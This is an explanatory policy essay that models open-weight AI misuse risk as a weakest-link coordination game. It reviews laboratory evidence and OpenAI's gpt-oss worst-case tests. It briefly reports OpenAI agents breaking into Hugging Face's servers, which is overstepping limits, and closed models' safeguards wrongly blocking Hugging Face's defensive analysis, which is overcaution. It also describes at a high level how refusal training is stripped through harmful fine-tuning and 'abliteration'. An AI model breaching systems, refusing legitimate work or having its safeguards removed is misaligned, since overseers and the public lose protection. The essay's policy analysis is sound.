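# Open-weight model risk as a weakest-link collective action problem

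## Open-weight releases and the idea of a shared safety level

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Several large developers publish such models, while others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model remotely. A model that can help a vaccine researcher or a network administrator can often also help someone who wants to start an outbreak or break into a hospital's computers, so developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and watch for people who try to get around the refusals. Once the weights are public, users can remove or avoid most of these protections. One argument in AI policy is therefore that protection from misuse is a public good, and that the least cautious developer able to build a dangerous model sets its level for everyone.

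### What a release hands over

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with suitable hardware and a fairly short program. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external disk but is far more than a home computer can hold in working memory. A model a hundredth of the size runs on a good workstation, and people without the hardware they need can rent it.

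The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science produced with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations, describes a scale of access to AI models. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, the public can use it through a chatbot, programmers can send it requests through an interface (an API), or customers can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The model stays on machines its provider controls in all these cases, but not when the weights can be downloaded. Full releases go further and include the training data and code. This is what "open source" properly means, though people use the term loosely for any downloadable model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none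 of them comes with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run the model and change it.

A provider that hosts its own model can see what users do with it and can cut them off. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could take these steps only because the requests passed through a system it runs. If the same people had run downloaded weights on their own computers, there would have been no account to ban, and quite possibly nobody would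 have noticed.

Safeguards fail after a release in two ways, depending on where they are located. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the provider's servers. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, says in a talk that users of open weights can trivially disable these (Casper, 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). In practice, users never install them. DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, acknowledges this in the risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company now tests every model it plans to open without the server-side guardrails, because those are not released with the weights.

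Refusal training does stay in a model when its weights are released, because it adjusts the weights themselves. But anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. They can fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, or use a method hobbyists call "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Developers have tried to make models resist such changes, with little success so far. According to Casper, the best techniques applied after the main training withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. Each step is one small update of the weights, so removing the safeguards takes little work compared with the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models.

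Users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because they can easily find copies with the safeguards already removed. In November 2025 Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by searching for "uncensored" and "abliterated". CBS News later counted more than 8,000 under "abliterated" alone. These counts include models of every size and don't measure what people do with them.

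Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because there is less for a later user to uncover. Casper reports that this made models roughly ten times more resistant to tampering than safeguards added afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite the same figure and add that the filtering may damage useful abilities too. A developer with a risky model can therefore withhold the weights, delay their release, or remove the dangerous capability first. Each option requires the developer to give something up, and all three count here as restraint.

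Nobody can take back a release, either. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can remove a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users. But removal does little to stop determined users, who can find a copy elsewhere or have already saved one. A provider can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, but Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor interviewed by GZERO Media, notes that someone who has downloaded a model can keep using the old version after its developer has found a serious flaw.

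Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy that DeepSeek commissioned, found the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version, as Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports. But anyone who saved the April weights still has them. The evaluators also warned that malicious users with enough technical skill could get round the August improvements.

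Attackers may still steal closed weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that data centres could keep out the best-resourced attackers.

Publishing a model's weights also has benefits, so it is not clearly a mistake. Open weights let researchers examine a model, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and let people adapt a model to languages that no large company serves. They can also help defenders. When agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation, because the safeguards on the leading closed models had misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. Withholding weights therefore deprives people other than the developer of these benefits, and anyone arguing for restraint has to take that loss into account.

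### Who publishes weights

Five of the eight main open-weight developers in late 2026 are Chinese. Moonshot makes Kimi K3, and DeepSeek makes V4 Pro, which Hoje Macau described on 1 December as the company's most advanced model. Alibaba recently released the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which drew more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to *Open source*, a page on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro are among the strongest open models in a comparison that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

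Outside China, Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, as the Hindustan Times (2026) reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025, its first open-weight release since 2019. The French company Mistral has just published Clipstral, a model of only 1.24 billion parameters for searching images, video and text. Nvidia plans to release the first of its open Nemotron 4 models in early 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

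Developers decide model by model whether to release weights, so these companies can't be sorted into cautious and careless ones. Alibaba gives away Qwen3.8-27B but sells its larger Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, only through an API, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records. OpenAI likewise keeps its flagship closed. The danger of a release also depends on the model, and a small image-search tool poses little risk. The argument about shared safety therefore has to start with which developers can produce a model with a particular capability, such as giving substantial help with building a pathogen. At first, that may be two or three companies with closed models. Other developers reach the same capability later, and some of them release their weights. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months.

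### Three ways of making up a shared level

In economics, a public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from those who did not pay. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Because people benefit whether or not they contribute, they are tempted to free-ride, leaving others to contribute. Protection from AI-assisted attacks fits the definition well. If no one manages to start an engineered epidemic, everyone is spared, including the customers and shareholders of companies that took no precautions.

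How badly free-riding damages a public good depends on how contributions combine. For a long time economists assumed that they add up. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules, and Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* later applied all three to the reliability of computer systems, illustrating each as a way of defending a city. Here x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the amounts the n contributors put in, and X is the level of the good that all of them enjoy.

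Under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. In Varian's example, a city has a single wall whose strength depends on the total work of its builders. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions follow the same rule, because a tonne saved in one country does as much for the climate as a tonne saved in another, and a country that does nothing reduces the total only by its own share.

Under the maximum rule, which Hirshleifer named "best shot", X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). If a city had several walls, only the highest would count. Vaccine research is the standard example. If one of ten laboratories finds a vaccine that works, the failures of the other nine do not reduce the benefit.

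Under the minimum rule, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), the result is a weakest-link good, such as a city wall that attackers cross at its lowest point. Hirshleifer illustrated this with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. In Brooks's retelling, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast, as high or as low as he likes, and the whole island floods when the water tops the lowest stretch. A neighbour who has built two metres higher gets no extra protection. Other examples in the literature include a convoy that must sail at the speed of its slowest ship and a pretty village with one eyesore.

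### The claim

The weakest-link argument puts open-weight releases under the minimum rule. Take a dangerous capability c, and let D(c) be the set of developers able to build a model that has it. Each developer i in that set makes a decision about its model that leaves the public with some degree of protection pᵢ, high if it keeps the model behind a monitored service and low if it publishes the weights. The shared safety level for that capability is then

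S(c) = min pᵢ, taken over all i in D(c).

The developer at which the minimum falls is the least cautious releaser.

Suppose six developers can each build a model that gives real help with some kind of attack, and each model is scored for safety out of 10. A monitored, hosted model gets a 9 rather than a 10 because determined users sometimes trick such models. A model with published weights gets a 1 rather than a 0 because an attacker still needs hardware and some skill. The scores are invented, but they illustrate how much the shared safety level depends on the rule used to combine them.

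| Rule | All six withhold | Five withhold, one publishes | Four withhold, two publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 54 | 46 | 38 |
| Maximum | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Minimum | 9 | 1 | 1 |

If developers' safety efforts added up, as emission cuts do, five careful developers out of six would secure 46 of a possible 54 points, about 85 per cent. Under the minimum rule, they secure no more than the sixth developer's level of safety. The last column further weakens the case for restraint, because a second release changes nothing once one developer has published.

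The formula uses the minimum because an attacker needs only one model and can try several. Being refused by five of them might delay him by an afternoon. For the attacker, the relevant measure is the maximum, meaning the best help available from any model, much as a health ministry needs only one working vaccine. This reasoning assumes that the published model is a substitute for the withheld ones, meaning that it would serve him about as well for the same task. It also assumes that developers' decisions are the main barrier to the harm. Both are factual assumptions that have to be checked separately from the formula.

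For any one capability, the shared safety level is the lowest level of protection that any developer has ever chosen. As training gets cheaper, more developers enter D(c), and each new member can lower the minimum but not raise it. The people of Anarchia can repair a low stretch of wall after a bad winter, but a developer that publishes weights and later regrets it cannot restore its old pᵢ, because the copies are still out there.

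People draw four conclusions from this. Some hold that a single developer's restraint achieves nothing while its rivals release, because its own weights would add little risk beyond what theirs already create (little "marginal risk"). Others reply that restraint still buys time before the capability spreads and earns trust that later agreements will need. A third group concludes that nearly every capable developer must take part or be made to, since one company or state that stays out can undo what the rest have agreed. A fourth group rejects the weakest-link model, arguing that the least cautious release does not by itself determine how safe everyone is.

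## The weakest-link game and how people play it

Whether careful developers can keep the shared safety level up depends on what each gains from restraint and what each expects the others to do. Economists study such problems with the weakest-link game, or minimum-effort game, in which each player pays for its own contribution and the smallest contribution determines the benefit they all receive.

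### The game and its equilibria

Suppose n developers can build a model with some dangerous capability. Each chooses a level of caution sᵢ between 0, which means publishing the weights with no precautions, and 1, which means full restraint. Developer i then receives

uᵢ = b · min(s₁, …, sₙ) − c · sᵢ.

Here b is the value of full protection to the developer. This value comes from avoiding attacks on its own staff and customers, avoiding a public backlash, and whatever concern its managers have for everyone else. c is what the developer loses through full restraint, including users and the goodwill of outside programmers. For now, b is greater than c for every developer.

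If every developer has settled at 0.6, one that goes up to 0.8 pays an extra 0.2c and gains nothing, because the minimum stays at 0.6. One that drops to 0.4 saves 0.2c but lowers the minimum to 0.4 and loses 0.2b, which is more. So each developer stays at 0.6. The same reasoning works at 0.1 or 0.9, so every common level is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Unequal levels are never an equilibrium, since any developer above the minimum could save money by coming down to it.

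In an equilibrium where every developer chooses level s, each receives (b − c)s, so all of them would be better off at 1 than at 0.6, and at 0.6 than at 0. But no developer can raise the group's level by moving first. A group can therefore stay at 0 even though every member would prefer a higher common level and none has misjudged its own interest.

A good that follows the sum rule creates a different problem. Suppose the benefit depends on the developers' average caution, which is the sum divided by n, and there are six developers with b = 3 and c = 1. A developer that moves from releasing (0) to restraining (1) raises the average by a sixth. It gains half a unit from this but gives up one unit, so it does better by releasing whatever the others do. Even if the other five restrain, the sixth gets 2.5 by free-riding and only 2 by joining them. The result is a six-player prisoner's dilemma,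 in which all six release and get 0 each, though they would get 2 each if they all restrained.

Under the minimum rule, a developer that releases while the other five restrain gets 0, because its release removes the protection their restraint would have given it. Weber points out in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the weakest-link game therefore lacks the incentive problem of the prisoner's dilemma. He treats it as a version of the stag hunt, also called an assurance game, in which hunters bring down a stag if they all keep to their posts, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to go after a hare. Each player prefers to cooperate if, and only if, it is confident enough that the others will.

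### How much confidence restraint takes

Now make caution all or nothing, so that a developer either withholds its weights (s = 1) or publishes them (s = 0). With b = 3 and c = 1, one developer faces these payoffs:

| Its choice | All the others restrain | At least one other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 2 | −1 |
| Release | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the chance that all the others restrain. Restraint then pays 3q − 1 on average and release pays 0, so restraint is worthwhile when q is at least 1/3, or c/b in general. If each of the n − 1 others restrains with chance p, independently of the rest, q equals p^(n−1) and the condition becomes

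p^(n−1) ≥ c/b.

With a single rival, p must be at least 0.33 for restraint to be the better choice. With five rivals, p must be about 0.80 for each of them, because five independent 80 per cent chances multiply to about 0.33. The table gives the lowest p for other group sizes and costs.

| Developers | Cost is 1/10 of benefit | Cost is 1/3 of benefit | Cost is 2/3 of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
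| 3 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Even a developer that values protection at ten times the cost of restraint needs to be at least 63 per cent confident that each of five rivals will hold back before its own restraint is worthwhile. Valuing protection more lowers the confidence required, but by less as the group grows.

The threshold is also a tipping point. If six developers in the middle column each put p at 0.85, they all restrain, which gives them grounds to put it higher next time. If six developers with the same preferences each put p at 0.75, they all release, which confirms their doubts.

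The formula treats the rivals' decisions as independent, which they probably aren't. Government pressure or news of an attack may influence several companies at once. In the extreme case, where all five rivals make the same choice, a one-in-three chance that they restrain is enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the size of the group stops mattering. Linking developers' decisions, for instance through a pledge that takes effect only once everyone has signed it, can therefore make restraint worthwhile without making any single developer more cautious.

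### A developer that prefers to release

Suppose a seventh developer gains the capability, and its cost of restraint exceeds its benefit. Its business may depend on giving weights away, or its managers may think the danger is exaggerated or expect the harm to fall on other countries. Say that b = 1 and c = 1.5. If the other six restrain, restraint earns this developer −0.5 and release earns it 0. If any of them releases, restraint earns it −1.5 and release earns it 0, so it does better by releasing whatever the others do.

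The other six players' preferences haven't changed, and each would still get 2 if all seven restrained. But the minimum is now 0 whatever they choose. Restraint would lower each player's payoff by 1 without raising the minimum, so their best reply is to release as well.

Six developers can solve the game through trust. Once they believe that the others will hold back, nobody has to police the agreement, because a developer that breaks it makes itself worse off. With a seventh developer, trust is not enough, because the better the six understand its position, the surer they are that it will release. Its payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for releasing or a payment for holding back. With these numbers, the six would gain 12 in total if the seventh held back, and a payment of slightly more than 0.5 would be enough to persuade it, but each of the six would rather the other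 five paid.

Suspicion alone can produce the same result. If six developers all prefer joint restraint, but each thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that any given rival is the sort that always releases, then p is at most 0.75. That is below the 0.80 they need, so all six release. An outsider would probably conclude that none of them had ever cared about safety.

A developer's market can also put it in the always-releasing group, whatever its managers believe. The formula gives a releaser 0, but a company that alone publishes a strong model may get an extra gain, g, by winning users because its rivals held back. If g is below 2, the six developers still do best by restraining together. If g is above 2, each would prefer to release alone while the others restrain, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though every developer values protection at three times the cost of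 restraint. Which game they are in therefore depends partly on how much a lone releaser gains, which outsiders can't easily measure.

### Releases by mistake

A developer that trusts its rivals and has no wish to get ahead of them can also make a harmful release. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each agent acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

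Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good. Six well-meaning developers each study the question, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that all six get it right is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, which leaves a 47 per cent chance that at least one publishes. With twelve equally careful developers, that chance rises to 72 per cent, because there are more opportunities for error and a single mistake is enough for the model to be published.

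The developer that publishes is likely to be the one that underestimated the danger most. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A developer that is alone in thinking a release is safe has a similar reason to recheck its assessment.

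To get the group's risk down to 10 per cent, each of the six would have to cut its error rate to about 1.7 per cent. Pooling their judgements would reduce the risk further with less effort. If nobody published until four of the six had judged the model safe, the chance of a harmful release would be about 0.1 per cent on the same assumptions. This overstates the benefit of pooling, because developers that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. The curse is also weaker for such developers. If all six always erred together, they would publish wrongly 10 per cent of the time, as often as one developer alone.

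Bostrom and colleagues defend a "principle of conformity", under which an agent in this position should, roughly, defer to the group. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the principle does badly when judged against history, and quotes a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection has some force for open weights, because researchers and defenders lose out whenever a group decides against a useful release. But a developer can later reverse a mistaken decision to withhold a model, but not a mistaken decision to publish it.

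Mistakes also reduce trust. If every developer has a 10 per cent error rate, even a rival that fully intends to restrain does so with a probability of only 0.90. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is high enough to make restraint worthwhile for six developers. Twelve developers need a probability slightly above 0.90, so restraint is no longer worthwhile for any of them, even though they all want the same outcome and know that the others do too.

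### What players do in the laboratory

The theory doesn't predict which of the many equilibria a group will reach. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the experiment that most later work copies. Each player picked a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, learned the lowest number in the group, and played again. A player earned $1.30 in a round when everyone picked 7 and $0.70 when everyone picked 1. Someone who picked 7 while another player picked 1 earned only $0.10.

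In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest number chosen was 1 in every round after the third. Fixed pairs did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7. Weber later gathered fifth-round results from several experiments that used variants of the game. The last column below applies the threshold formula to the 1990 payoffs, as if players chose only between 7 and 1.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 | Confidence needed in each other player |
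|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | about 95% |

Few players start with the lowest number. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, ran the game with groups of 24. In the first round, 44 per cent chose 7, the highest number, and only 7 per cent chose 1. From the thirteenth round on, at least 90 per cent chose 1 or 2. Most players had been willing to choose higher numbers, but they kept losing money because a few others chose low, so they lowered their own choices. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, likewise attributes the 1990 results to players' uncertainty about one another, and finds that the usual theoretical rules for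 choosing among equilibria do not explain them.

Larger groups don't always fail. Three of the eight groups of eight that Riedl and colleagues observed under the standard rules held 7 for part of the session. They also cite work by Engelmann and Normann in which Danish participants often coordinated well in groups of up to six. The table therefore shows fairly clearly that larger groups tend to coordinate less well, but it is a poor guide to exactly how many players are too many.

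Letting the players talk to each other helps small groups coordinate, but it is less reliable in larger ones. Weber reports that Charness found communication helped small groups, but that two other teams found large groups still had trouble coordinating when they could talk. Riedl and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the evidence on communication and leadership, with good results in very small groups and mixed results in somewhat larger ones. One likely reason is that a message has to persuade each listener and also convince them that it persuaded all the others, so a single doubter can undo its effect.

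#### Starting small

Weber's own experiment, published in 2006, tested whether a large group could succeed if it began as a small one. Each session had twelve students. In five control sessions all twelve played from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 every time. In twelve other sessions two students played several rounds by themselves, and then the others joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew.

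In nine of those sessions, newcomers could see the group's record before they joined. When these groups first reached twelve members, the lowest choice was 7 in three sessions, 5, 4 and 3 in one session each, and 1 in the other three. In the remaining three sessions, newcomers joined without seeing the record, and the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. No control group ever had a lowest choice of 7. But seventeen sessions is a small sample, and the difference between the grown groups and the controls is only weakly significant when each session counts as one observation.

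How fast groups grew also mattered. In a follow-up that Weber describes, four people acting as managers chose how fast to grow their groups, and all four expanded too quickly at first. Two started again more slowly and ended with twelve-member groups whose lowest choices were 6 and 7.

For AI, this suggests making an agreement while only two or three developers have a given capability, and adding others after they have seen the agreement hold. But Weber chose when newcomers joined his experiment and gave them the same payoffs as the founders. A new developer gains the capability whenever it succeeds in training the model, whether or not the others are ready, and it may prefer to release the weights.

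#### Raising the reward

Weber's method doesn't help a group whose effort has already fallen to the lowest level. *A Change Would Do You Good*, a 2004 working paper by Brandts and Cooper, looked for a way to raise effort in such groups. Players in "firms" of four each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each hour cost a player 5 pesetas of laboratory money, and all four players received a bonus for each hour worked by whoever worked least. For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 pesetas an hour, and the lowest effort was zero in 71 per cent of cases. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 pesetas in most of the firms and left it at 6 in the rest.

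At a bonus of 6, a player who goes from 0 to 10 hours spends 50 pesetas and earns 60 only if the other three do the same. That is worth doing only if the player is at least 94 per cent confident that each of them will. The required confidence falls to 85 per cent at a bonus of 8 and 71 per cent at a bonus of 14, so the small increase should help much less than the large one. (The working paper gives 76 per cent for a bonus of 14, which doesn't follow from its own payoffs.)

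In the published version, Brandts and Cooper (2006) report that raising the bonus improved coordination, but that large increases worked no better than small ones. Pausing the game and announcing an unchanged bonus did not improve coordination. When they later cut the bonus again, firms that had recovered mostly stayed at the higher level. They argue that the increase served mainly as a signal, since all four players saw it at once and each could guess that the others would respond. Players could also see all four effort levels after each round. In a related experiment where players saw only the lowest, far fewer firms recovered.

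Evidence that a modest, temporary incentive can turn a group around is encouraging for anyone who wants to subsidise caution. But firms in the laboratory could recover from zero effort because each round started afresh. A release of weights is permanent, so an incentive has to be in place before the first release of a given capability. After that, it can only help with the next capability.

#### Choosing partners

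The most striking success came from letting players choose whom to play with. In the main experiment by Riedl and colleagues, each player picked an effort level from 1 to 7 and chose which group members to play with, and a link formed only if both sides wanted it. A player's benefit depended on the lowest effort among their partners. Having fewer partners reduced a player's earnings proportionally, so nobody gained by withdrawing.

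When players could choose their partners, nine of the ten groups of eight reached a minimum effort of 7 within ten rounds. In groups of 24, the minimum effort averaged 5.4 over the session, against 1 in groups of the same size without a choice of partners. The standard model that Riedl and colleagues used predicted the lowest possible effort in both kinds of group, which was badly wrong for the groups that could choose. In the article based on this work, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) report that choosing partners raised earnings by about 50 per cent.

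Exclusion was the main reason players raised their effort. In the groups of eight, players who matched or exceeded a partner's effort almost never lost that partner in the next round. Players who gave less than a partner, and less than anyone else that partner was linked to, lost the link 38.5 per cent of the time. More than 70 per cent of the players excluded in this way then raised their effort, and the others took them back. In the groups of 24, the share of possible links in use fell to 59 per cent by the third round, but from the eleventh round it never dropped below 97 per cent, because by then the threat of exclusion was enough to keep effort up.

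Of the laboratory results, the benefit of excluding low choosers transfers worst to open weights. Excluding a low chooser protected the other players because that person's choice no longer counted towards their minimum. Developers and governments can refuse to trade with a company that publishes a dangerous model, but this only puts pressure on the company and doesn't protect them from attackers who download the model. According to the abstract of *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016 version), choosing partners still helped when exclusion did the excluded player no material harm. That result fits the idea that much of the benefit came from protecting the excluders, although embarrassment at being left out could also explain it.

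### From students to developers

All the players in these experiments knew that everyone in their group faced the same payoffs. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) describes players in the original experiments as uncertain only about each other's choices. Developers are also unsure how dangerous a capability is, which rivals can build it, and what those rivals would gain from a release. More importantly, every player did best when everyone chose the top level, so none resembled the seventh developer, whose costs exceed its benefits. The experiments show how often groups fail even without such a player, but they provide no evidence that slow growth or a small bonus would work with one.

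Company decision-makers may coordinate better than individual students. Companies usually make release decisions in teams, and Riedl and colleagues cite a study by Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter in which sets of five players coordinated better when each "player" was itself a small team. Coordination is also easier if only two or three developers can build a model with the capability in question. But groups of three in Weber's table reached the top level only 18 per cent of the time, far less often than pairs.

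Timing may help developers more than either of these. The laboratory players all chose at once and were committed for a full round before they learned what the others had done. A company that withholds its weights can watch its rivals and publish at any time, but it can't take back weights it has published. A developer that holds back alone may therefore lose much less than the −1 in the payoff table suggests. Suppose it notices a rival's release after a tenth of the period and then publishes too. It loses only 0.1, and it still gets 2 if nobody releases. Holding back is then worthwhile whenever the chance that all the others do the same is at least 0.1/2.1, or about 5 per cent. With five rivals, the required probability that each one holds back falls from 0.80 to about 0.54.

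That lower figure assumes that a developer loses little by publishing second. If the first company to publish a capable model wins most of the users and the outside programmers who build on it, a developer that waits will have lost most of what it feared losing by the time it sees the release. The threshold then moves back towards 0.80.

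## The view that one developer's restraint achieves nothing while rivals release

Withholding weights helps a developer only until a rival releases a model that would serve an attacker about as well. After that, the attacker can download the rival's model, and the hospital he means to attack is no safer. Honest users also download the rival's model and build tools around it, and many of them won't switch when the careful developer eventually releases its own.

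On this view, a developer that withholds its weights while rivals release theirs loses users, revenue and some of its influence over how people build on open models. Researchers and defenders who would have preferred its model also lose out, and nobody is safer. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on selfishness. A manager who cares only about public safety has no more reason to withhold the weights than one who cares only about profit, because the level of safety is the same either way.

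The same conclusion follows from the minimum rule. If p stands for the protection that each developer's decision leaves the public with, a release by developer j lowers the shared safety level by

Δⱼ = (lowest p among the other developers) − (lowest p among all developers, including j).

In the earlier example with six developers, the first to publish lowers the shared level from 9 to 1, so its Δ is 8, while the second developer's Δ is 0.

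This reasoning holds only if a rival model is already public and is a real substitute. A looser version relies on a rival's expected release, but such expectations can be self-fulfilling, as in the assurance game.

### Marginal risk

Δ is a simple form of what people in AI policy call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess it. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), that proposal followed an earlier policy brief that urged people to judge open models against closed ones or older technology.

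Kapoor and colleagues thought researchers had warned about open models but hadn't asked what attackers could do without them. A language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, for example, but the same information is on the internet. Their method has six steps. The analyst specifies the threat and likely attackers, describes the risk without open models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

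The method doesn't always favour release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to tools that search software for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. But they judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and easily get round its guardrails.

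Kapoor and colleagues asked about open models as a class, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A developer preparing a release asks the narrower question of what one more open model adds to those already available, and the answers can differ greatly. If two of the six developers publish, together they lower the shared level from 9 to 1. But each developer's Δ is 0, because the other's model is also public. Each can truthfully tell a regulator that withdrawing its own release would have changed nothing. Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method was not a complete guide to release decisions and would not by itself coordinate the people who make them.

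### OpenAI's release of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied this reasoning in detail when it published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability under OpenAI's own safety framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The answer to this second question depends on what rivals have published, whereas the "High" threshold is fixed.

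Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little about an open model after releasing it. But the permanence of a release is at least as good a reason to give more weight to the fixed limit.

#### The tests

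The researchers played the part of a skilled attacker who had good training software and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. First they trained gpt-oss-120b further, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and a fairly small set of specialist questions. In part of this training, gpt-oss practised finding mistakes that OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. The researchers trained another version on 264 hacking puzzles.

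For biology, they compared the result with o3 and three open models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how (multiple choice) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
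| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than the rivals |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It still fell short of human experts at correcting faulty protocols.

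Extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking, and every version scored below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system would probably be detected.

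OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but they did not accept that it would significantly advance the frontier.

#### How much the comparison shows

OpenAI's comparison with rival open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harmful tasks but didn't fine-tune the rivals, and it gave them no browser in its main biology tests. A determined attacker could have drawn more harmful capability from Kimi K2 than the researchers did. This supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little.

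The comparison with o3 is less useful for judging marginal risk. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 trained to comply with all requests, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. Most attackers would get less, so an open model that matches this version may give them something new. The o3 results matter more for the first question, since OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

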